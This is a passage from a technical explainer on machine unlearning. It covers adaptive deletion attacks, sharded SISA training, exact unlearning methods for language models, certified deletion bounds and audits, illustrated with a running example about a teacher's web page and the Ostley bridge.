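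Somebody now queries the system and requests the deletion of every example that it gets right. Both copies of each remaining example are in the same part, so only one model in three gives the right answer and the vote is always wrong. Full retraining would divide the data afresh and get about two thirds of the remaining examples right. The system therefore fails the definition of Gupta and colleagues for every value of ε, even though they require only the first of the two inequalities. Their definition allows an observer to become too confident that the company retrained.

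They also attacked neural networks trained on three image collections. Each collection was split into two or six parts, with one public model trained on each part. Networks tend to be more confident on images they trained on, so the team guessed that each image belonged to the part whose model was most confident about it. They deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the parts, then checked whether the models for those parts had become less accurate than the others. Under full retraining, this would happen half the time, by symmetry. With the sharded system, the rate differed from one half, so the deletions had left a detectable trace of how the company originally divided the data.

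The weakness comes from random choices that the company makes during training and reuses after a deletion. Methods that draw fresh randomness after each request, such as the one from Sekhari and colleagues, already withstand adaptive requests. For the others, Gupta and colleagues prove that hiding the random choices is enough. The company adds noise to whatever it publishes, so that the answers reveal little about how it divided the data. Each answer uses up part of a fixed allowance, and the company has to retrain in full when the allowance runs out. They admit that the constants in the proof are too large to be useful in most realistic settings. In the image experiments, though, much less noise than the proof requires defeated the attack, with a modest loss of accuracy.

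The gap remains in newer work. Koloskova and colleagues note that their definition covers a series of deletions, provided that the requests don't depend on the released models.

### Is matching a retrained model enough?

Chourasia and Shah go further and argue that under adaptive requests even perfect retraining may fail to delete a record. In their simplest example, the model is the sum of the records, each of which is −2, −1, 1 or 2. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, with sum −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with sum 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive record does. The first dataset shrinks to {2} and the second to {−2}. The company recalculates the sum from scratch and publishes 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. An observer who never saw the first sum or the requests, but knows how people react, can tell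 whether the deleted records included −1 or 1.

Something similar could happen in Ostley. Suppose the old model's output reveals that the teacher sang in a certain choir, and the other members, alarmed, have their own pages deleted along with hers. The retrained model then answers questions well about every club in town except that choir. An observer who knows roughly what happened could infer from the gap that she was a member, although nothing from her page went into the new model.

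They also give a more damaging example, in which the model is the median of a list of numbers. The first median is one person's record. Other people see it and replace their own records with the same number. When the original owner deletes her record, the median usually stays the same because of the copies. If hers is the tenth request, an observer who sees only the model published after it can identify her record with a probability of at least 99%. Every step was exact retraining, but the deleted information had moved into the retain set through a released model, as it did with the quiz questions.

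Their second objection applies even to requests fixed in advance. Suppose a company publishes a noisy count of its dog owners every day and secretly keeps a tally of deleted dog owners, which shifts each published count very slightly. Each release meets the certificate's limit, but the j-th release can reveal up to ε/j about a deleted record, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. At ε = 1 the total is about 9.8 after 10,000 releases, far beyond any useful certificate. Growth this slow would rarely matter in practice, but companies do keep intermediate calculations to speed up later deletions, and a certificate for one release doesn't limit what these reveal over many releases.

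Chourasia and Shah propose replacing the retrained model with any procedure that never sees the deleted record or any request that the record influenced. The procedure receives the original dataset with only that record swapped for another, rather than the retain set left after everyone has reacted with their own requests. The company also may not keep hidden calculations that depend on deleted data. In the strictest version, an observer who studies every model released after the deletion gains an advantage over chance of at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. The constant model passes, and they think it should, since it contains no information about anyone. They fault the older definitions because a valid deletion can fail them.

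Under adaptive requests, a method provably cannot meet the new definition if its models expose the remaining records, because other people's reactions can then carry one person's data into later models. If the training and deletion steps are both differentially private, the deletion limit and the privacy limit for each release add up. For example, a deletion limit of 0.1 and a privacy limit of 0.05 for each of ten releases that people can react to give a total of 0.1 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.6. Differential privacy often reduces accuracy considerably, so many companies would find it harder to meet this definition than to retrain.

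Supporters of the older standard can reasonably reply that the sum example is a success. Gupta and colleagues take the requests that arrived as given and compare the model with one retrained on the remaining data. In the sum example, the final model depends only on the remaining record, and the leak comes from how people behaved. That counts as deletion if the teacher was promised that her page would no longer shape the model, but not if she was promised that nobody could work out what was on it. Retraining alone can't guarantee the second promise, because it also depends on what other people do.

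Later definitions by Koloskova et al. and Sarmasarkar et al. adopt only part of Chourasia and Shah's proposal. They too accept as the reference any procedure that lacks the deleted data, but their reference procedure runs on the retain set as it stands.

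## How does sharded training make deletion exact?

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training so that a company can delete the teacher's page without repeating the whole training run.

### Shards, slices and votes

The company randomly divides its pages into groups called shards, with each page in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard. These *constituent models* share a design but exchange no gradients or parameters during training. If the teacher's page is in shard 3, it can affect only the model for that shard.

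The company also divides each shard into slices. It trains the shard's model on slice 1 and saves a copy of the parameters, continues on slices 1 and 2 together and saves another copy, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard. If the teacher's page is in slice 3, the company loads the copy it saved after slice 2 and repeats the later stages without her page.

Slicing saves more work when the deleted page is in a later slice. Suppose a shard has four slices and every stage makes the same number of passes over its data. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, or 10 in all. Deleting a page from slice 1, 2, 3 or 4 takes 10, 9, 7 or 4 units, respectively. The average is 7.5, a quarter less than retraining the shard from the beginning. With more slices, the average saving approaches a limit of one third. Slicing needs extra storage for the saved copies of the model, though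 many companies save copies during training anyway.

When a user asks a question, every constituent model answers it and the system returns the majority answer. The voting rule is not learned from the training data, because a learned rule would also need to be updated after deletions. Bourtoule and colleagues considered an extra model that learns which constituents to rely on for each input, but it improved accuracy too little to justify retraining it after deletions.

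### Exact compared with what?

The repaired system has the same distribution as one that the same procedure would build from the retain set. The models for the other shards never used the teacher's page, so they are exactly what they would have been without it. The copy from before her slice hadn't used it either, and every later stage runs on the remaining pages with new random choices. *FedShard* (2025), a method for models that many clients train together, states that a record doesn't affect the result if it affected neither the starting model nor the data used from then on. This rule applies at every stage, so ε and δ are both zero for the whole system. The company adds no noise, and the argument works for large neural networks as well as simple models.

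But the division of the other pages must not depend on hers. Assigning each page to a shard and slice at random, independently of the other pages, meets this condition. If the company instead uses a clustering program to put similar pages in the same shard, the program might have divided the other pages differently without hers, and a fresh run would then train several models on different data. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, raise this objection to APA, which groups data by similarity to train recommender systems built on language models. Exact deletion from such a scheme may require running everything again.

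Even splitting the pages into equal shards, as Bourtoule and colleagues do, breaks the condition slightly. After two deletions from the same shard, that shard is two pages smaller than the others, which a fresh equal split would never produce. With millions of pages in each shard, this hardly matters. Deletion requests chosen in response to the released models are a more serious problem, as the attack by Gupta and colleagues showed.

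The reference here is a fresh sharded run, which can behave very differently from one model trained on the whole retain set. A single model trained on everything might learn the dog's name, which appears only on the teacher's page. With five shards, only one constituent model can learn the name from that page, so a system that needs three matching votes will almost never give it, even before she requests deletion.

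The two kinds of system also differ in accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, a single network's first guess was right 76.15% of the time, and the sharded systems of Bourtoule and colleagues did 18.76 percentage points worse on average. An observer could tell the two kinds apart by their test scores. A company that adopts SISA can truthfully report ε = 0, but the comparison is with a system it might never have built if it didn't expect deletion requests.

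### The bridge in five shards

Suppose the company uses five shards, and the 20 pages that give the opening year happen to be split evenly, with four in each shard. The teacher's page is in shard 3. When she asks the company to delete it, the company repeats part of the training for that shard's model and leaves the other four models alone. Shard 3 still contains three pages that give the year as 1932, so all five models can still vote for the right year.

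Suppose each of the five models gives the right year with probability 0.8, their errors are independent, and deleting one page lowers the retrained model's probability to 0.7. The chance that at least three models are right then falls from about 0.94 to 0.93. A fresh sharded run on the same division of the remaining pages would also give 0.93, so the deletion is exact even though the system still usually gives the right year.

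Now suppose the owners of all 20 pages ask for deletion. Every shard contains four of the pages, so the company has to retrain all five models, which takes about as much computation as starting again. None of the new models has trained on a page that states the year, though the system may still give the year if other pages imply it. The method and its guarantee are the same as before, so if the system fails to give the year, that is because somebody identified all 20 pages and put them in the forget set.

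SISA does not help find the pages that need deleting. If the company misses one in shard 5, that shard's model may still learn the year. The other four models will probably outvote it, so a visitor would see nothing wrong, but someone with the parameters of all five could query the fifth directly.

### How quickly the savings disappear

When the company handles several requests together, the cost depends on how many shards they touch. If there are S shards, one randomly placed page misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and K such pages all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The average number of shards that the company must retrain is therefore

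S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

For five shards this gives 1 for a single deletion, 3.36 for five deletions and 4.94 for twenty.

Bourtoule and colleagues measured SISA's speed-up with 20 shards of 50 slices each. The speed-ups in the table are relative to retraining a single model once for the whole batch of requests, and the formula above gives the number of shards touched.

| Task | Requests | Average shards touched, of 20 | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
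|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet loss is in top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

By the formula, about 95% of the shards need retraining once there are three times as many requests as shards, and the measured advantage disappears at roughly this point. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) found that in the worst case, when every shard needs an update, SISA took about as long as full retraining on a collection of handwritten digits.

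Bourtoule and colleagues find their numbers encouraging because, according to figures from Google, only about one record in a million receives a deletion request. But the number of requests grows with the dataset. At that rate, a company with a billion pages would receive about 1,000 requests, and if it handled them in one batch, it would need more than 300 shards to avoid a substantial amount of retraining. It could use smaller batches, but then it would have to retrain more often.

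With more shards, each model trains on less data, which does little harm on simple tasks. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) increased the number of shards from 5 to 200 for a small classifier that labels sentences positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 80.73% to 78.56%, while the time to retrain one shard fell from about 0.19 seconds to 0.0035. ImageNet is harder because each shard contains only a few examples of each of its thousand categories. Averaging the models' confidence in every label, instead of counting votes, reduced the average loss in top-five accuracy from 16.14 points to 11.77.

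Accuracy improved more when every constituent model started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and the shards were used only for a second collection of small photographs. With ten shards, the loss in top-1 accuracy was about 4 points. With this setup, the deletion guarantee covers only the second collection.

A company can also guess who is most likely to request deletion and group their data in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this for a service in three countries with different deletion rates. On average the company had fewer examples to retrain on, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also warn that people whom a model treats unfairly may be the most likely to withdraw their data, so grouping them could make the predictions less fair.

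### Data added after pretraining

Sharding is harder to use with large language models because a system with five shards has to store five complete models and run all of them for every question. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, consider SISA impractical for language models because of the storage and computation needed to save, retrain and run so many copies. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) adds that a company can't shard the data of a model it has already trained and released. Most work on exact deletion for language models therefore deals with data that a company adds after pretraining, where the datasets and the changes to the model are smaller.

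*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S3T, a method that keeps the pretrained parameters fixed and trains only adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to the model's layers. S3T divides the data into shards and slices as SISA does, but it gives each slice its own layer. The adapter on the last layer learns from slice 1, the adapter on the layer before it learns from slices 1 and 2, and so on. To delete an example in slice 3, the company switches off the adapters that trained on slice 3 and keeps the others, which requires no training.

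Early slices are still a weak point because a deletion from slice 1 disables every adapter, so S3T trains several copies on different orders of the slices. Four slices might be ordered 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. If a deletion hits slice 1, the last copy still has usable adapters from slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion hits slice 2, S3T can use the copy that began with slices 3 and 4. With five shards of 32 slices and eight orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed retraining from scratch, and up to three times as many in other configurations. In a test on images, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to process 1,000 deletion requests, and full retraining took 25 times as long.

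Training slice by slice did little harm to language models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 50.5 before fine-tuning, 51.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 51.6 after slice-by-slice fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning added only 1.3 points, so this test could hardly have revealed a large loss.

S3T is "exact" in a looser sense than SISA. After a deletion, the working model contains nothing from the deleted example, but it has also lost every other example in the same slice. A fresh run on the retain set would use those examples, so the system fails the definition from Guo and colleagues until the company retrains. If the Ostley pages were fine-tuning data, a request to delete the teacher's page could also make the system lose other pages that give the year.

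Kuo and colleagues avoid running many models by merging them into one. They fine-tune a separate copy of a pretrained model for each client and add the resulting parameter changes together in a single model. To delete a client's data, the company repeats that client's fine-tuning, with the same random choices and on the same kind of hardware, and subtracts the resulting parameter changes. This requires using the data one last time. If 500 clients leave one by one, the company repeats 499 client fine-tuning runs in total, compared with about 125,000 if it retrained a joint model after each departure.

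Simple merging works badly with many clients because their changes interfere. When 200 models were merged, each fine-tuned on questions about one invented author, the result did no better than the model before fine-tuning. To prevent this interference, the system keeps a mask for each client, with one bit per parameter that records whether that client's training changed it. Before any training, the company randomly picks a direction, up or down, for each parameter, and every client's training may move the parameter only in that direction. Each mask then depends only on that client's data, so a deletion doesn't require rebuilding the other clients' masks. With masks, the average probability of the correct answer on the same 200 authors was at least 0.94. The masks for 500 clients take up about as much storage as 16 full models, and the system must know which client is asking to apply the right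 one.

Some companies adapt a model without changing its parameters, by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) studies how to delete such examples. Removing one from the prompt takes no training, but the deletion is exact only if the other examples are chosen as they would have been had the deleted one never existed. The paper's method, ERASE, sorts the examples into clusters and picks one from each. It uses the clustering method of Ginart and colleagues, which rounds the cluster centres to a coarse grid so that removing one example rarely changes them.

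The longer prompt increases the computation needed for every answer, just as extra shards do. Muresanu and colleagues therefore ask how many questions a service can answer per deletion request before ordinary fine-tuning, with retraining after each request, would take less computation. For ERASE with two examples, on a set of sports questions, the limit was about 5,200 per deletion request. A service that answers millions of questions a day and receives a few deletion requests would far exceed that limit.

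Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, trains a single model in the ordinary way but logs the run in enough detail to repeat it. The log records the examples in each batch, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete an example, the system loads the last copy of the model saved before that example first appeared and repeats the rest of the run with a blank in its place. In one test, the system trained an existing language model with 2.8 billion parameters on new text, then deleted a random 5% of that text. Every parameter matched a separate run with the same blanks, down to the last bit.

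The saving is small unless the deleted examples came late in training. With perfectly placed copies and one pass over the data, one random deletion means repeating half the run on average, and 20 deletions mean repeating 95.2%. The 5% deletion took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Deleting one page takes less work with five shards, since the company repeats at most a fifth of the training. For the 20 bridge pages, neither method saves much.

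The match also depends on leaving the blanks in place. When the system instead repacked the remaining examples into new batches, the parameters of a smaller model differed in all four tests. Both runs use only retained data, so a company that promises an exact match has to say which run it means.

### Data from pretraining

The teacher's page is an ordinary web page, so it is most likely in the pretraining data, which none of these methods can remove. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of separate parts to pretraining. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of several sub-networks. The team first trained a model on public web text. Each owner of a private dataset can then train a module alongside a frozen copy of that model, without showing the data to anyone else. The team used seven collections,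 including news and Reddit posts, as substitutes for private datasets. Across 31 tests, models of up to 37 billion parameters did 41% better on average than the public model alone.

An owner can withdraw by removing their module, with no further training. The remaining system is the one the other owners would have built without that dataset, provided that nobody has tuned the router on all the modules together, which is an optional step. But this method deletes only whole datasets. To remove one news article, its owner would have to retrain the news module. To remove a page from the public text, the team would have to retrain the public model and then every module, because every module was trained to work with that model.

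In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) aim to make single documents removable. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are active for every article, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article uses its own random set of 100 neurons from the pool. Facts that only one article contains tend to settle in that article's set, because training on other articles changes those neurons less often than the shared ones. To remove an article, the company stops using that article's set or changes the parameters of those neurons to zero.

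The model mostly lost facts that came from a single article and kept facts that several articles mention, in tests on 200 randomly chosen facts of each kind. On average it behaved much like a model retrained without the article. If the 20 Ostley pages were Wikipedia articles, deleting one would probably leave the year in the model, as it does with SISA.

The result is close to retraining in these tests, but it isn't exact deletion, because the shared neurons trained on every article, including the deleted one, and no proof limits how much of its influence remains in them. The random sets also overlap. Each neuron in the pool is active for 1.25% of the articles, or about 75,000, so setting an article's neurons to zero also removes a little of what the model learned from many others.

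## How is a guarantee given without full retraining, and does it hold?

Sharding has to be in place before training begins, whereas certified methods can start from one ordinary model. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, divide the job into two parts. The company first moves the model's parameters towards the ones that retraining would give, and proves an upper limit, Δ, on the distance that remains. It then adds enough random noise to hide a difference of that size. If the noise follows a bell curve and ε is at most 1, its standard deviation must be at least:

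σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

At δ = 0.00001 the square root is about 4.84. If the company has proved that its model is within 0.01 of the retrained one, it needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.048 at ε = 1, or 0.48 at ε = 0.1. The required noise grows without limit as δ approaches zero, so a method that relies on this kind of noise always needs δ above zero.

The noise must be added to every parameter because the direction of the remaining difference depends on the deleted data. Noise of 0.048 on each of 10,000 parameters moves the model a distance of about 4.8. With a billion parameters, hiding the same gap of 0.01 moves the model about 1,500. Koloskova and colleagues name this as a limit on how far their method can scale.

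### A Newton step for linear models

Guo and colleagues worked out the recipe for linear models, which multiply each feature of an input by a parameter and add up the results. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the total loss, which includes a penalty on large parameters. For the losses they consider, this total is convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

Deleting an example changes the bowl slightly, so the old parameters now sit on a slope instead of at the bottom. Newton's method estimates where the new bottom is:

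new parameters = old parameters − (slope ÷ curvature)

The company calculates both quantities at the old parameters, using only the retain set. With many parameters, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, with a row and a column for each parameter, and dividing by it means inverting it.

Suppose a model with one parameter, w, estimates the length of the Ostley bridge from three pages, which say 40, 44 and 54 metres. With a squared-error loss and no penalty, the best estimate is the average, 46. The teacher who wrote the page that says 54 asks for its deletion. The loss on the other two pages is (w − 40)² + (w − 44)², which has a slope of 16 and a curvature of 4 at w = 46. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives a step of 4, which lowers the estimate to 42, the average of 40 and 44. If all three pages had said 44, the slope would have been zero and the estimate would have stayed at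 44.

The step is exact here because a squared-error loss has constant curvature, so Guo and colleagues can certify such models with ε = 0 and no noise. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, has a loss whose curvature varies, so the step slightly misses the minimum. The slope that remains at the new parameters is the *gradient residual*. It is zero only if the step reached the retrained solution exactly, and otherwise its direction can reveal something about the deleted example.

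For logistic regression, with inputs scaled to a length of at most 1, the residual's length is at most 1 / (λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty strength. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01.

To hide the residual, the company draws a random number for each parameter during training, multiplies each parameter by its number and adds the products to the loss. This tilts the bowl in a random direction. At the bottom of the tilted bowl, the slope of the original loss exactly cancels the tilt. An observer who has the parameters and all the retained data can therefore calculate the tilt of a retrained model, but learns only some random numbers. For a model after a Newton step, the same calculation gives the tilt plus the small residual. To distinguish the two models, the observer would have to tell whether a random draw had been shifted by a tiny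 amount.

### The removal budget

The residuals of successive deletions add up. The noise can hide a total of at most

budget = σ × ε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the random tilt. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is about 2.28. If each deletion uses 0.01 of it, the company can delete 228 examples. Before the next one it must retrain from scratch on the remaining data, with a new tilt. Until then, the certificate keeps the same ε however many examples have gone.

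The general limit on the residual is very loose, so Guo and colleagues calculate a tighter one from the data for each deletion. When they tested this on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, the tighter limit was several orders of magnitude smaller than the general one but still well above the true residual. Removing oddly shaped digits required much larger corrections than removing typical ones, because the model depends more on them. Deleting many examples in one step saves computation, but the general limit grows with the square of the number deleted.

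A larger tilt and a stronger penalty allow more deletions but make the model less accurate. On the scene photographs, a classifier that could support more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for one that supported none. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, versus 124 seconds for retraining.

### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training can end in any of them, so there is no one retrained solution to step towards. Koloskova and colleagues avoid estimating one. They first scale the parameters down, if necessary, until their overall length is at most a chosen limit C. Any two models within this limit are at most 2C apart, so using Δ = 2C in the noise formula already gives a valid certificate. But with C = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires noise of about 194 on every parameter, which would destroy the model.

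They therefore spread the noise over many steps of training on the retain set. At each step they clip the gradient, shortening it if it's longer than a set limit, and then add fresh noise. The proof compares two runs of these steps, one starting from the company's model and the other from a model trained only on the retain set. Clipping limits how much a single step can widen the gap between the runs, whatever the shape of the loss, and the noise added at each step hides part of that gap.

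Another version, model clipping, limits the length of the parameter vector instead of the gradient at every step. Here ε stays fixed, and each step multiplies δ by a constant below 1. If the constant is one half, 17 steps bring δ from 1 to below 0.00001. Neither proof assumes anything about the loss or how the company trained the original model.

The team tested both versions at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, deleting a random tenth of the images. The networks had about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and 20,000 for small colour photographs. After the noisy steps, the team continued training on the retain set without noise until the accuracy recovered. To reach 40% accuracy on the photographs, both versions needed 10 passes over the data and retraining needed 18. To reach 50%, the two versions needed 23 and 24 passes and retraining needed 30. The advantage shrinks as the target rises, and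 Koloskova and colleagues accept that full retraining may be the better choice for a company with enough computing power.

In a third test, they added a small new network on top of ResNet-18, a standard image network that others had trained on public photographs, and certified deletions from the new part. Their method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy on 100 categories, compared with 34 for retraining.

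It's also unclear how much of the original model survives the noise. In one run on the photographs, 30 noisy steps reduced the accuracy almost to zero, and ordinary training then overtook the retrained model within about one pass. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the network still held useful information. But with the settings they report, each step halved every parameter and added noise of 0.25, so 30 steps shrank the original values about a billionfold. Training probably resumed from something close to random numbers, and the fast recovery may have had more to do with the scale of those numbers than with any information left from the original model.

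*Rewind-to-Delete*, which returns to a saved copy and continues on the retain set, calculates Δ by following two runs from the same starting point, one on all the data and one on the retain set. Each step adds a small difference between them and can also widen the existing gap. Let L be a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and η the learning rate. One step can then multiply the gap by up to 1 + ηL. When the forget set is small, the noise is roughly proportional to

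(1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K

where T is the number of steps in the original run and K the number that the company repeats. Suppose a step can widen the gap by 1%. After 1,000 steps, the expression is about 20,960 if K is close to zero and 20,810 if K is 500, so repeating half the run lowers the noise by less than 1%. After 100 steps, repeating half lowers it by 38%. The proof is therefore of most use for short training runs.

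It also assumes that L is finite, that no gradient exceeds a known length, and that every step uses the entire dataset. *Descend or Rewind?*, a paper from 2025, studies stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches.

*Rewind-to-Delete* reports tests on a small network that predicts whether a hospital stay will last more than a week, and on a ResNet-18 that labels photographs of celebrities as male or female. In the tests, Mu and Klabjan deleted all the data of randomly chosen people, 1% to 2% of the total, and measured the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. That chance stayed at about 0.73 for the hospital data. For the photographs it fell from 0.984 to between 0.948 and 0.953, while full retraining kept it at 0.984.

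These figures don't show the tradeoffs of a valid certificate, because the team trained on large batches rather than the whole dataset, estimated the constants from samples and, in this comparison, used a fixed noise level of 0.01 instead of the one the formula gives.

Before any deletion request arrives, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, compute and store an estimate of how the final parameters would have differed without each training example. A deletion then takes milliseconds, because the company only has to add the stored correction to the parameters. To delete several examples, it adds the correction for each. But each correction contains one number for every parameter, so with a million examples and 10 million parameters, the company would have to store 10 trillion numbers, or 40 terabytes at four bytes each.

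### What about large language models?

None of these papers gives a certificate for the pretraining of a large language model. The closest is an experiment by Guo and colleagues, who used a pretrained language model, RoBERTa, to turn film reviews into lists of features, and a linear classifier to judge whether each review was positive. Deleting a review took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining the classifier. As with the scene photographs, the certificate covers only the classifier, so it would not help the teacher if her page were in RoBERTa's training text.

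Each method is hard to apply at this scale for a different reason. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10^18 entries. The proof for rewinding requires every step to use all the training data, which for a language model would mean processing much of the web at each step. Clipped training doesn't have this requirement, but it needs noise on every parameter, and none of these papers tests it on anything larger than a small network.

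### Auditing the guarantee

A proof may contain a mistake, and a company may use a method where its assumptions fail. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore test deletion methods from outside. Their July 2026 audit produces a lower bound on ε that holds with 95% confidence.

They set aside 4,500 of the 45,000 training images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, as candidates for deletion. In each run they pick half of the candidates at random, train a network on these and the other 40,500 images, and then delete that half with the method under test. An auditor who sees only the resulting model guesses which candidates were in that half. The auditor first studies many similar runs to learn how confident the models are about each image when they have trained on it and then deleted it, and when they have never trained on it.

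Whichever half the team picks, a certified model is within ε of the same reference model, the one trained on the 40,500 images. Two certified models from different halves are therefore within 2ε of each other, if δ is zero. With M equally likely choices, the auditor can name the right one with a probability of at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

For certified methods, the team divided the candidate images into six groups of 750 and used three groups in each run. There are 20 ways to choose three groups out of six, so the auditor's chance of identifying the right three is at most 5% at ε = 0 and 28% at ε = 1. An auditor who was reliably right half the time would show that ε is at least 1.47. For the other methods, the auditor judged images one at a time and could abstain on the 1,500 it was least sure about.

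The table gives some of the lower bounds. In one set of tests the team drew the candidates at random, and in another it drew them from largely different categories than the retained images. The team also tested three of the methods on a small network trained on Shakespeare's plays.

| Method | Random images | Different categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |
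| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Training to raise the loss on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based step with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

Rewind-to-delete also scored low. The Hessian-based method from Zhang, Dong and colleagues comes with a proof, but in the test on random images it did worse than every method without one. After the deletion, the network was 67% accurate on the deleted images and only 51% accurate on new ones, so it had clearly kept some information about the deleted images.

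Sarmasarkar and colleagues' explanation is that the proof requires a convex loss, which a neural network doesn't have. But Zhang, Dong and colleagues say their proof does not need convexity, and their formula suggests a different explanation. They require the length of the parameter vector to stay within C during training. When the loss is not convex, their limit on Δ is always more than 2C, the greatest possible distance between two permitted models. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each parameter would then be almost ten times C. No network could work with that much noise, but the audited one lost only a few points of accuracy on new images, so it probably had far less noise than the proof requires and therefore never had a certificate.

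A high score can refute a claim because one successful attack is enough, but a low score may mean either that the deletion worked or that the auditor was weak. For example, training to raise the loss on the forget set has no proof, and it scored 0.17 on Shakespeare and about 80 on photographs.

The test of model clipping also could not produce a high score. With six groups and 100 runs, even an auditor who always guessed correctly would have shown only that ε is above about 3.2. Model clipping scored about 0 even when the team set its target ε to 100,000, at which the certificate excludes practically nothing. There was little to detect in the test of rewind-to-delete, because training on the full dataset at every step produced a network that was only about 4% accurate.

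Sarmasarkar and colleagues checked their auditor on two certified methods that are much simpler and easier to analyze mathematically. At a certified ε of 5, the auditor's best lower bounds on ε were 1.45 and 0.29. The certificates may have been looser than necessary, or the auditor may have missed something, and the bounds alone don't show which.

The audit also assumes that δ is zero, which no method that uses bell-curve noise can achieve. The team derived a version for larger δ, but it gives no useful bound with thousands of candidates. So even a high score strictly refutes only a claim with δ = 0. Still, a company could hardly defend a certificate with a small ε and a tiny δ after an auditor had identified most of its deleted images.

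### Residual knowledge on altered images

Hsu and colleagues found residual knowledge in more than 7% of a forget set. To measure it, they made many slightly altered copies of each image, then divided the share of copies that an unlearned model labels correctly by the share that a retrained model labels correctly. They counted any ratio above 1 as residual knowledge.

A certificate's limits still apply here, because altering an image is post-processing. If a retrained model labels an altered image correctly with probability 0.7, a certificate at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 requires the unlearned model's probability to be between about 0.67 and 0.73. At ε = 5, it can be as high as 0.998. A valid certificate therefore rules out a large average effect when ε is small, but not when ε is large.

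The measurement compares one unlearned model with one retrained model, but two retrained models would also differ from each other. If one recognises 80 of 100 altered copies of the image and the other recognises 70, the ratio is 1.14, even though neither trained on the image. The 7% is therefore evidence of leftover influence only to the extent that it exceeds the figure for pairs of retrained models.

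Hsu and colleagues also prove that an unlearned and a retrained model will "inevitably" disagree on some altered inputs. Their theorem assumes that the two models already agree on at most half of all possible inputs. Even then, the minimum probability of disagreement it guarantees is no higher than the 3 in 100,000 calculated earlier for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

Their experiments also included cases that no proof covers. For instance, they applied the Newton step from Guo and colleagues to a ResNet-18, although the proof is for linear models. Their results are therefore a good reason to distrust a certificate that someone has applied to a neural network without checking that the proof's assumptions hold.

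Their remedy is to train the model further so that it mislabels the altered copies. They consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above it, which makes sense if the only aim is to hide the images. But a model that mislabels these copies much more often than a retrained one is also easy to tell apart from it. They also acknowledge that guarding against larger alterations raises ε.

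## Why can a model that never saw the deleted data still know what they said?

A valid certificate guarantees that the unlearned model behaves like the reference model, so it can still answer what the reference model can. Suppose that models trained on all the data answer a question correctly with probability p, and models trained only on the retain set do so with probability r. Perfect deletion lowers the probability from p to r, which removes only the difference that the forget set made.

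As before, the reference model gives the Ostley bridge's opening year with probability 0.90 and the dog's name with probability 0.01. Suppose the original model gives the year with probability 0.91 and the name with probability 0.80. Deleting the teacher's page then makes the model much less likely to give the dog's name but barely changes how often it gives the year, although the deletion was equally thorough for both.

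### Measuring one example's effect

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined this difference for a single training example and used it to measure memorisation:

memorisation score of i = P(a model trained on all the data gets i right) − P(a model trained on all the data except i gets i right)

The probabilities are over the random choices of the training algorithm. Feldman considers an example memorised if its score is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. If the teacher's two facts count as separate examples, the dog's name scores 0.79 and the year 0.01. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph mislabelled "chair". A model can learn to repeat the label but would be very unlikely to produce it without training on that photograph, so the score is close to 1.

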